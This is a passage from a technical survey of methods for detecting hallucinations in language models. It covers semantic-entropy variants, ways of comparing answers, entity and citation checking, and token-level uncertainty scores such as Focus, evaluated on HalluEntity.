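Semantic entropy needs a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers match, and some pairs fall in between. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, use the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god. "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. Their alternative treats the $m$ samples as points in a graph and gives each pair a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The weight is the average of the probabilities that the first answer entails the second and that the second entails the first. With $W$ as the matrix of weights and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the score comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the graph's Laplacian $L$:

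$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}\qquad U=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k)$$

When the weights are 1 within each group of answers and 0 between groups, $L$ has one zero eigenvalue per group and all its other eigenvalues are 1. $U$ then equals the number of meanings, which is 3 in the birthplace example. A small doubt about whether two answers match changes $U$ only slightly. If the weight between "Leeds" and "Leeds, England" falls to 0.8, $U$ rises to 3.11, and if the weight falls to 0, $U$ rises to 4.

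One drawback is that $U$ does not depend on the sizes of clean groups. It is 2 whether ten samples split nine to one or five to five, whereas semantic entropy is 0.33 for the first split and 0.69 for the second.

Lin and colleagues also give each answer its own confidence score, equal to its average similarity to all the samples, including itself. With clean groups, the score is 0.6 for "Leeds", 0.3 for "York" and 0.1 for "Hull". These separate scores are useful because a user normally sees a single answer, and "Hull" deserves less trust than "Leeds" even though both come from the same set of samples.

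In a trivia test with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, keeping only the half of the answers with the most agreement raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. The graph-based scores performed similarly, and the choice of similarity measure mattered more. For example, answers to a question about why the plague of Athens was so devastating included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". A measure based on contradiction gave a low uncertainty score because these answers do not contradict each other. A measure based on entailment gave a high score because none of them implies the others.

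*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024), a later method in this family, computes entropy directly from the graph, so it needs no groups. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) combines several of these scores into one because they share most of their computation.

### Deciding whether two answers match

All these scores depend on the comparison between answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* checked its NLI model against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it right 93% of the time on trivia and 96% on questions about a given text. But the mistakes can involve the details that matter here. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked when BSkyB's digital service launched. Some of its answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

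Hoche, Guimard and Franchi argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) that the main weakness of this approach is how it compares answers. They tested the usual tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. An NLI model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, made the opposite mistake, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact, because the rest of the two sentences matched.

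Their remedy is an encoder trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They sampled several answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and had another model mark each one right or wrong. Two right answers to the same question should mean the same thing, while a right answer and a wrong one must differ in meaning. Training therefore moves the encoder's representations of right answers closer together and moves those of right and wrong answers further apart. No one has to label whether two answers match. The trained encoder also correctly groups identical wrong answers together.

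Hoche and colleagues tested the encoder on six other models with at most 8 billion parameters, three of which answered questions about images. The encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726, and that of a kernel language entropy score from 0.677 to 0.756. It also cut the time spent on comparisons from about 1.2 seconds per question to 0.03, because it processes each answer once instead of processing every pair of answers.

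The gain is large partly because the baseline was weak. On trivia, semantic entropy with the standard NLI model had an AUROC of only 0.577, barely better than guessing. Farquhar and colleagues got much better results with models of similar size, but they used GPT-3.5 to compare the answers. Using a capable language model for the comparison might therefore close part of the gap, though it would cost more to run. Still, the result agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that how a method compares answers matters more than the formula it applies afterwards.

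### Answers that never came up

Ten samples can easily miss a possible answer. If the model gives "Bradford" a probability of 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten samples will contain it. Discrete semantic entropy then assigns the missing answer a probability of zero. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that discrete semantic entropy therefore underestimates the true entropy.

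They first estimate how many meanings exist in total, including those not yet seen, and then correct the entropy. According to *SENECA* (2026), the correction follows a method known as Chao-Shen, whose standard form is:

$$\hat H=-\sum_i\frac{C\,p_i\log(C\,p_i)}{1-(1-C\,p_i)^{n}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the $n$ samples with meaning $i$, and $C$ is the coverage, which McCabe and colleagues calculate as the number of meanings seen divided by the estimated total. Multiplying by $C$ sets some probability aside for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning would appear in $n$ samples, so dividing by it gives more weight to rare meanings. In the birthplace example, if the samples contain three of an estimated four meanings, $C$ is 0.75 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.08. McCabe and colleagues found that the estimated number of meanings was also a good score for flagging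 wrong answers, at least as good as many more complicated methods.

Another approach is to score uncertainty by the total probability the model gives to answers missing from the samples. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) tried this, but the score ignores uncertainty among the answers that did appear. If a model gives "Leeds" and "York" a probability of 0.5 each, two samples may include both, and the score would then be zero despite the even split.

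Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of doubt in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They use evidence theory, which can assign weight to a set of answers without dividing it among the members. Unobserved answers add weight to the set of all possible answers, which represents total ignorance. Related answers, which ordinary grouping would have to merge or separate, can share weight as a smaller set. The researchers report a significant improvement over methods that consider only the observed answers.

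### Temperature, number of samples and cost

A higher temperature tends to raise these scores even though the model's knowledge is the same. Suppose each city in the birthplace example is a single token, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The entropy is 0.59 at temperature 0.5, 0.90 at 1 and 1.04 at 2. At temperature 0, every sample is identical, so all these scores are useless. A threshold chosen at one temperature will therefore not suit another.

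The best sampling temperature is uncertain. *Semantic Uncertainty* got its best results with OPT at 0.5, because higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues used 1.0 with newer chat models and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details.

Some chat models vary their answers too little at any normal setting. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on one question set were identical in all ten samples. They trained the model to vary its wording more, hoping that its answers would also differ more in meaning when it was unsure. This training raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on that question set from 0.705 to as much as 0.759, compared with 0.720 after ordinary fine-tuning. On real Google queries, however, ordinary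 fine-tuning raised it from 0.676 to 0.745, and the best of the new methods reached only 0.752. Only people who can retrain the model can use these methods.

Sampling takes a lot of computation because the model must write another answer for each sample, and a model that reasons first must also write out its reasoning each time. But the first few samples bring most of the benefit. Lin and colleagues found that three samples were already useful with LLaMA 13B. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of samples from 20 to 4, the correlation between their prompting scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

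Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) use only one extra answer in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*. They make the model begin it with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be", then check whether the answer changes. In a test with GPT-3 on about 1,000 questions that require several facts, the answer changed in 55% of cases where the original answer was wrong and 12% of cases where it was right.

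The expression of doubt seems to contribute little, since the figures were 67% and 17% when the extra answer began with "It must be". Human annotators judged whether the answers matched, so these figures exclude the mistakes that an automatic comparison would add. Researchers have also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activations. Once trained, these probes don't need the extra samples.

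### Finding the error in a long text

Long texts are harder to check because the samples may cover different facts. One biography of a chemist might mention her doctoral supervisor while the other nineteen discuss her prizes. A detector that checks whether each sample supports the sentence about the supervisor will find no support in those nineteen, even if the sentence is true. SelfCheckGPT's prompting method has this weakness, and it scores only whole sentences.

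Farquhar and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to regenerate each sentence of a biography, since the new sentence might be about the person's family instead of their profession. They therefore ask about each fact directly:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving away the facts in the claim.
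3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

The calculation includes the original claim so that the score reflects disagreement with what the model first wrote. If more than half the answers to a question include wording such as "unknown" or "not available", the program sets the uncertainty to its maximum.

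The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They checked the 150 resulting claims by hand and found that 45 were wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) and than simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. It also worked best for discarding up to the most doubtful fifth of the claims. When more claims were discarded, P(True) did slightly better. The size of these differences is uncertain because the test included only 45 errors, all from one model.

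The procedure needs 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a typical biography in the test, besides splitting the text and writing the questions. Farquhar and colleagues identify the questions as the main source of mistakes, because some miss the point of the claim. The score applies to the whole claim, so if a claim contains two names and a date, the score does not show which is wrong.

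## How are names, dates and citations checked one by one?

An entity check compares each name, date and citation in a text with a source outside the model, such as a document, a database or the web.

In an invented example, a model writes "Ruth Calloway taught chemistry at Durham from 1974", but Calloway actually taught chemistry at Dundee. A full check has five steps, and each can fail.

| Step | Correct result | How it can fail |
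|---|---|---|
| Find the entity spans | "Ruth Calloway", "Durham", "1974" | The program skips "chemistry", which isn't a name but could also be wrong |
| Assign types | Person, organisation, date | The program takes Durham for a city and searches a list of places |
| Resolve each name to a record | The chemist, and Durham University in England | The program picks a novelist called Ruth Calloway, or a college in Durham, North Carolina |
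| Test that each entity exists | Both exist | The database has no record of Calloway, so the program flags a real person |
| Test that the relation holds | She taught at Dundee, so the sentence is false | The program finds a page that mentions both Calloway and Durham, and accepts the sentence |

The first step, extracting the items to check, can miss some of them. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran a standard entity extraction tool on a sentence that described John Russell Reynolds as an English physician and neurologist. The tool picked out only his name and "English", so a check based on its output would not have tested his profession. Prompting a language model to list the important phrases worked better.

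Matching a name to the right record, known as entity linking, can be difficult. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (Bono, Belotti and Palmonari) tested five open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 2,000 names from tables. For each name, each model made ten attempts to choose the right record in Wikidata, a public database, usually from at least 45 candidates. TableLlama, a model specialised in tables, chose correctly every time for 79% of the names, but Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 15%. Each model chose the same wrong record in all ten attempts for between 1% and 10% of the names. A checker that uses a language model for entity linking can therefore make confident errors itself.

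### Checking a summary against its document

The easiest place to check entities is in a summary, because the program only has to search the original document. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, proposed a simple measure, entity precision, which is the share of named entities in the summary $h$ that have a match in the source $s$:

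$$\text{prec}_s=\frac{N(h\cap s)}{N(h)}$$

In one example, a summary of an article about coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands compares them with people in the UK, which the article never mentions. Two of the three countries named in the summary appear in the article, so the summary's entity precision is 67%.

The matching rule accepts any part of a name, apart from words like "the", so that "Obama" can match "Barack Obama". But it would also match "Michelle Obama" to an article that mentions only her husband, and "Durham University" to an article about any other university. Nan and colleagues found no wrong matches when they checked ten summaries by hand, but that is too few to rule them out.

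The share of a summary's named entities that appear in its source article has also been used to clean up training data. In XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, only 79% of the entities in the reference summaries appeared in the articles. This is because each summary was originally the article's first sentence, and the rest of the article did not always repeat the names. A model trained on such pairs learns to add names that are not in the article.

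The pairs with unmatched names made up about a third of the data. Removing them raised the entity precision of summaries by BART, a small model of that period, from 93.6% to 98.2%. Training BART to list the main entities before writing the summary raised precision to 99.0%. The filter ignored dates, times and numbers, because the same date can be written in many ways, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors in dates.

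### Separating true additions from false ones

Entity precision counts every name missing from the document as a mistake, but some of these names are correct. In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker" and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* tries to separate such true additions from false ones by comparing two probabilities. The researchers remove the entity $e$ from the summary and use one model to fill the gap from the remaining words $c$. A second model fills the same gap but also receives the source document $S$:

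$$p_{\text{prior}}(e)=P(e\mid c)\qquad p_{\text{post}}(e)=P(e\mid c,S)$$

A document about Mr Juncker and the European Parliament makes his full name and title more likely in a summary, even though the document contains neither. A false title would probably have a low probability both with and without the document, since the document should add little support for it. A classifier compares these two probabilities, and whether the name appears in the document, with the same information for the 20 most similar labelled entities.

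For training and testing, annotators labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries by BART. The documents supported 68% of them. Another 16% were true additions, and 15% were false or unverifiable ones. The remaining 2% were details from the document in the wrong role. For example, one summary gave a man's home town, Swansea, as the location of a power station.

The classifier was right about whether an entity was factual 91% of the time, compared with 81% for a rule that rejected every name missing from the document. However, about 85% of the entities were factual, so accepting every entity would have been right about 85% of the time. When the classifier also had to separate supported entities from true additions, it found only 56% of the false additions, and it was right about 71% of the entities it labelled as false additions. The researchers had also removed the cases like Swansea before the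 test.

### Searching the web for doubtful phrases

Most answers do not come with a document to check against. Varshney and colleagues search the web instead, and use token probabilities to decide what to search for. Their procedure works on one sentence at a time:

1. The model lists the important phrases in the sentence it has just written.
2. A program scores each phrase by its lowest token probability, which an average could hide.
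3. For each phrase with a low score, the model writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?"
4. A program searches the web, and the model answers the question from the results.
5. If the answer is no, the model rewrites the sentence using what the search found. It then continues from the corrected text.

Researchers tested whether probabilities could reveal factual errors in articles GPT-3.5 wrote about 150 well-documented topics, checking the first five sentences of each by hand. The probabilities were a weak guide. Scoring each sentence by the lowest probability among its important phrases gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.62, compared with 0.57 when all the words counted and about 0.48 for guessing.

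Searching caught 88% of the wrong phrases, compared with 46% when the model answered the questions from memory. The 88% figure comes from searching for every phrase, not just the doubtful ones. Skipping phrases with high probabilities saves searches but can only lower recall, because it misses errors the model was confident about. Precision was 58%, so about four in ten flags were false alarms. When it judged whole sentences, the check rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

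False alarms matter less if the rewriting step leaves correct sentences correct, and only 3% of the correct sentences it received became wrong. It fixed 57.6% of the wrong sentences that the check had caught. Using the procedure throughout the writing of an article reduced the share of wrong sentences from 47.5% to 14.5%, whereas the repairs alone should have left about 24%. Varshney and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 made more errors after an earlier error, so correcting a sentence early probably prevented some later mistakes.

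Some repairs fixed one problem but created another. In an article about Harry S. Kennedy, GPT-3.5 had described him as the 35th president of the United States. After the search, it changed the name to John F. Kennedy, which made the sentence true but irrelevant to the article.

Claim-level checkers look up whole statements instead of phrases. FActScore, which Fadeeva and colleagues used to label their biographies, splits a text into short claims and uses a language model to check each one against Wikipedia passages. FActScore doesn't need a web search, but it is of little use for subjects Wikipedia doesn't cover. SAFE, a 2024 tool from Google DeepMind, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, then uses a language model to run several Google searches and judge the results.

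SAFE is thorough, but it requires many searches. Each five-sentence passage in the GPT-3.5 test contained about 16 important phrases, so searching for each phrase once takes about 16 searches. Checking 16 claims with SAFE, at five searches each, would take 80, plus the model calls to write the queries and judge the results. Probes that use a model's internal activations require no searches.

### Questioning a model about its own citations

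Entity checks are most clearly useful for citations, because a title usually identifies one work and publishers want people to find it. Invented citations can also have serious consequences. In 2023, a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers for a brief that cited several cases ChatGPT had invented.

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested six models by asking each for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. A title counted as invented if an exact-phrase web search found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of these labels, and each agreed with at least 99. GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles, ChatGPT 60% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat 66%. These are all old models, and they had no access to search.

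The researchers then tested whether a model could detect references it had invented without using an outside source. In the direct method, they asked the model ten times whether a work exists and calculated the share of "yes" answers. In the indirect method, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the work, and had the same model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. As with other sampling methods, disagreement counts as a sign of error.

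With GPT-4, the indirect method had an AUROC of 0.878 and the best direct question had one of 0.887. The indirect method was more accurate than the direct one for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, and combining the two methods worked best for every model. Neither method worked well on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The indirect method fails when an invented title suggests a likely author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, the model always named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Many of the invented titles were similar blends of real ones, so this is not a minor weakness. The method can also reject a real paper if the model has learned its title but not its authors.

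There is little reason to rely on such questioning to check citations. Running all the methods on 3,000 titles from the three OpenAI models cost about $337, while web searches for the same titles cost $75 and gave answers that the experts almost always agreed with. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are "impractically expensive" and that a publication index would be more accurate. Their experiment is more useful as evidence that a model can often tell real names from invented ones, even after writing the invented ones itself.

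### Invented references in published papers

Invented references still appear even though some models can now search. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some titles fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as a misread PDF or a missing database entry, so they subtracted the failure rate from before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the remaining failures made up 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. They estimate that papers from 2025 in the four collections they studied contain 146,932 invented references.

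This method cannot identify which references are invented. The total is probably an underestimate because a reference with a real title and made-up authors would count as genuine. Papers whose text showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the idea that language models are largely responsible.

Fabricated references were still becoming more common in early 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that fabricated references at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

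Peer review catches few invented references. In the bioRxiv preprints that Zhao and colleagues traced to a published version, 85% of the invented references were still there after publication. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where three to five reviewers had read each paper. Even specialists in language models publish invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three of the field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025.

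### How well do citation checkers work?

Software can search for references much faster than reviewers can. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems with the other 33, including wrong authors, broken identifiers and works they could not trace.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
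|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it also flagged half of the good references. Many of the tools' mistakes came from misreading references in PDF files, or from searching databases that lacked the work or had incomplete records.

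Nearly a third of these test references had problems, so precision would be far worse on ordinary papers, where invented references are much rarer. If 0.39% of references were invented, as on arXiv, there would be 39 in every 10,000. At the rates in the table, Hallucinator would flag about 34 of them along with some 3,900 real ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. *Testing Our Foundations* had a similar problem in practice. Its screening flagged 464 references as suspicious, but careful manual checks confirmed only 30 as invented. These tools are still useful for deciding which references a person should look up, but nobody should reject a paper on their output alone.

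Web links are easier to check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten commercial systems that could search the web. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see whether it had ever worked. Dead links with no archived copy had probably never existed, and their share ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real.

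Rao and colleagues then let three models from 2025 use this check while they wrote. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of the links, often because a website blocked automated visits, though most of those pages existed. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

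A working link or a real title doesn't show that the source supports the sentence citing it. *MuninAI* (2026) describes CiteTracer, a framework that separates the question of whether a source exists from the question of whether it supports the sentence. Answering the second question requires a person or another model to read the source.

### Real names in false statements

Every entity check has the same gap. An existence check accepts the claim that Ruth Calloway taught at Durham University because both exist, even if she did not teach there. This is the main limit of checking names one by one, and it probably applies to most errors involving entities. Mishra and colleagues counted more than three times as many errors with a single wrong entity as errors about things that do not exist.

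Research on entity checks has often set this problem aside. Nan and colleagues left false relations to future work, and the classifier for true and false additions was never tested on the Swansea cases. The good results above therefore mostly concern names that don't belong in the text at all.

One possible compromise is to count how often two names occur together in the model's training text. If Calloway often appears near Dundee and never near Durham, a sentence linking Calloway to Durham deserves a closer look. There is some evidence that such counts are related to what a model has learned. *Hallucinated but Factual!* compared a model trained on BBC articles with one trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Where the BBC-trained model gave a true addition a much higher probability than the other model did, the name appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar BBC training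 articles and 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

But this only shows that the model has seen the name in similar articles, not that it has learned the right relation. Calloway might appear near Durham many times because she studied there. A true but obscure fact might have no matches. Companies also rarely publish their training text, so Agrawal and colleagues had to use web search instead.

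Testing the relation itself requires a question that includes both entities, like the one about Rick Mahler's birthplace, and a source that answers it. Even then the check can fail. GPT-3.5 wrote that Matthew Aylmer, a naval officer, joined the Royal Navy in 1790 and served in the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars. After searching the web, it corrected the date to 1678 but still said he served in those wars, the first of which began in 1792. The man, the navy, the date and the wars are all real, so confirming that each one exists would not reveal the error. The procedure did not check the corrected sentence before continuing with the article.

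## Can uncertainty scores point to the wrong entity?

Looking up every name in a text takes many searches, so it would help if token probabilities could show which names to check. Yeh and colleagues tested whether they can with HalluEntity, a set of 157 ChatGPT biographies divided into 18,785 labelled pieces, about 15% of which are wrong.

### How the labels were made

The biographies came from the data behind FActScore, which already included lists of short claims checked against Wikipedia. Yeh and colleagues started with 183 responses and dropped those in which ChatGPT refused to answer. GPT-4o then grouped the words of each biography into pieces and labeled them using the claims' labels. In the earlier example of a man with the right birth date but the wrong birthplace, only "Ramos Mejia" is labeled "false", because the rest also appears in a true claim. The researchers checked and corrected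 GPT-4o's output by hand.

They call every piece an entity, but many are not named entities. The sample answers they gave GPT-4o include "is", "an", "acting career" and commas as separate pieces, all labelled true. This matters for the results below because a detector gets credit for scoring a comma lower than a false birthplace.

The labels also have some errors. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *HalluEntity*, the journal version of the study, that Wikipedia leaves out many true details about people's lives, so FActScore may have marked some true claims as unsupported. They searched Google when GPT-4o disagreed with FActScore, but this would not catch mistakes that both made.

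### Where the errors are

Names, numbers and other nouns are wrong much more often than prepositions. The table shows how often each type of word appears in the biographies and how often it is part of a wrong entity.

| Type of word | Share of all words | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 15.1% | 11.7% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Other nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
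| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |

These figures count words, so a wrong five-word entity counts as five errors. Even a preposition can count as an error, such as the "of" in the name of the wrong university. Among named entities, people's names had the lowest error rate, at 13.4%, probably because the prompt already contained the person's name.

Errors also become more common later in a sentence. In the first six words, 9% were wrong, compared with 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. This is probably because sentences in a biography tend to start with the person's name or "he" and end with a place, date or title.

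### How Focus works

Yeh and colleagues compared five scores. Likelihood, entropy, CCP and SAR were described earlier, and the fifth is Focus. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, designed it to imitate how a person checks facts. A language model, which need not be the one that wrote the text, reads the finished text and computes a probability for each token. The method then has five steps:

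1. Insert a type tag, such as "date", before each named entity and compute the probabilities again. After "Caquatto was born in", the model originally gave high probabilities to the first words of towns such as West Chester and Coral Springs, which made the correct year, 1992, look doubtful. With the tag, the three most probable options all related to dates, and "West" fell to 0.03.
2. Correct for rare words. Multiply each option's probability by its inverse document frequency, a number that is higher for words found in fewer documents, and rescale the results to add up to one.
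3. Compute a base score $h_i$ for each token $t_i$ from the corrected probabilities $\hat p$ and their entropy in bits, $H_i$:

$$h_i=-\log \hat p(t_i)+2^{H_i}$$

4. Keep only the keywords, which are named entities and other nouns, and ignore all other words.
5. Add a penalty to each keyword that depends on earlier doubtful keywords:

$$\hat h_i=h_i+\gamma\sum_{j<i}w_{ij}\,\hat h_j$$

The term $2^{H_i}$ is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. In the earlier example where "Leeds" had a probability of 0.40, this term is 3.7, so the base score before any corrections is 0.9 + 3.7 = 4.6.

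The rare-word correction can change probabilities substantially. Suppose the model gives a rare surname a probability of 0.3 and a common word 0.7, and their document-frequency weights are 8 and 1. The correction raises the surname's probability from 0.3 to 2.4/(2.4 + 0.7), or 0.77.

The weights $w_{ij}$ in the last step come from the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the current prediction. They add up to one across the earlier keywords. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9, so the penalty shrinks each time it passes from one keyword to the next.

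This step is needed because a model often becomes confident in an error once the text contains it. In one passage, GPT-3 falsely wrote that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics. The first "2012" had a much lower probability than the second, where the model's attention was largely on the first. The penalty therefore adds some of the first mention's uncertainty to the second.

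Zhang and colleagues tested each step on the 1,908 GPT-3 sentences from the SelfCheckGPT study. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, with LLaMA 30B processing the sentences. As before, guessing scores 73% on inaccurate sentences and 27% on accurate ones.

| Version | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average base score over all tokens | 82.1 | 47.2 |
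| Keywords only | 83.0 | 45.8 |
| With the penalty | 86.7 | 54.9 |
| With type tags | 88.9 | 65.1 |
| With the rare-word correction | 89.8 | 65.7 |

The penalty and the type tags accounted for most of the improvement, while restricting the score to keywords hardly helped. The full method came close to SelfCheckGPT's NLI version without 20 extra samples. But the tags depend on software that can mistake one type for another. In one case, it labelled the television drama *The Great Ambition* as an organisation.

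### How well the scores did on HalluEntity

Yeh and colleagues tested seventeen open models, from the 2.7-billion-parameter phi-2 to Llama 3 70B and the even larger Mixtral 8x22B, on biographies written by ChatGPT. Each model computed its own probabilities for the text. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have worked better or worse.

The next table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Precision and recall are measured at the threshold with the highest F1, a type of average of the two. The last column applies these rates to a typical biography with 120 entities, 18 of them wrong.

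| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Flags in a typical biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% | 74, of which 13 are errors |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% | 93, of which 15 are errors |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% | 120, of which 18 are errors |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% | 35, of which 9 are errors |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% | 31, of which 12 are errors |

Likelihood and entropy were only slightly better than guessing. At its best threshold, CCP flagged everything, which is useless for finding errors. Focus was clearly the best, but more than 60% of its flags were false alarms. These figures are also optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same biographies they tested on.

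CCP beat likelihood in the tests by Fadeeva and colleagues. In those tests, most of the models scored their own text, and each score covered a whole claim. Either difference could explain why CCP did so much worse here. CCP still had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than likelihood, at 0.25 against 0.17, so its highest scores contained some useful information.

Focus's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Because the method ignores everything except keywords, it gives low scores to words like "is" and "the", which are almost always correct. As a made-up example, suppose that 90% of the wrong entities and 40% of the correct ones are keywords. A rule that scores every keyword 1 and everything else 0 would then have an AUROC of 0.75, even though it contains no information about which names are wrong. Such a rule would be a useful baseline, but the study did not include it among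 its five scores.

Results on other tasks support this suspicion. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compared methods on 12 tasks, including summarisation, translation and question answering, with one score per answer. Focus averaged 0.392 and perplexity 0.385, but perplexity did better on trivia questions. These results suggest that separating names from function words helps little when a detector only has to rank whole answers.

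All five scores performed worst on the biographies with the fewest errors. When less than 10% of the entities were wrong, the highest F1 was only around 0.2. This is partly because precision falls when errors are rarer. The low F1 is still a problem for anyone who wants to use these scores on newer models, which make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT did in 2023.

A detector is more precise when it can compare the output with a reference text. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) breaks each sentence into small facts that add one detail at a time, and uses an NLI model to check them against the reference. For the sentence "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China", if the reference supports "cultivated in China" but not "cultivated in northern China", the program flags only "northern".

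On HalluEntity, the best version of this method had an AUROC of 0.80, about the same as Focus, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.55, compared with 0.40 for Focus. Prompting GPT-5.2 to find the errors gave 0.78 and 0.37 on the same two measures. The comparison with Focus is rough because the results come from separate studies. The labels came from checking claims against Wikipedia, which may favour methods that use a reference.

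### False alarms on correct names

Focus caught most of the wrong named entities in HalluEntity, but it also flagged many correct ones. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, it flagged "American" and the film *A Bronx Tale*, both correct.

One reason, described earlier, is that several entities could correctly come next. ChatGPT wrote that Hicks appeared in "films such as" *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*, and any of the three could have come first. If a model has learned all three films and gives each a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.10, the same as if it had not learned his birthplace and split its probability equally among three places. The type tags in Focus don't help, because all the options are films. Yeh and colleagues give a formula for Focus that leaves out the tags, so their version may have had more false alarms than the original.

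Uncertainty scores can also mislead when a name is rare. A model that has seen little text about a person will give their stated birthplace a low probability whether or not it is correct. The score then shows that the fact is unfamiliar to the model, but not that it is wrong. This is especially likely when one model scores text that another generated.

The rare-word correction only partly addresses this. It raises the probability of every uncommon word in proportion to its rarity, so it raises a wrong but rare surname as much as a correct one. It also adds no information about the person.

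*False Positives in Entity-Level Hallucination Detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong about tests of the same five scores, reports false alarms with every method, particularly on technical terms and names with several tokens. Its possible explanations, rarity in the training data and loss of context when a program combines token scores, are only hypotheses, and it gives no figures.

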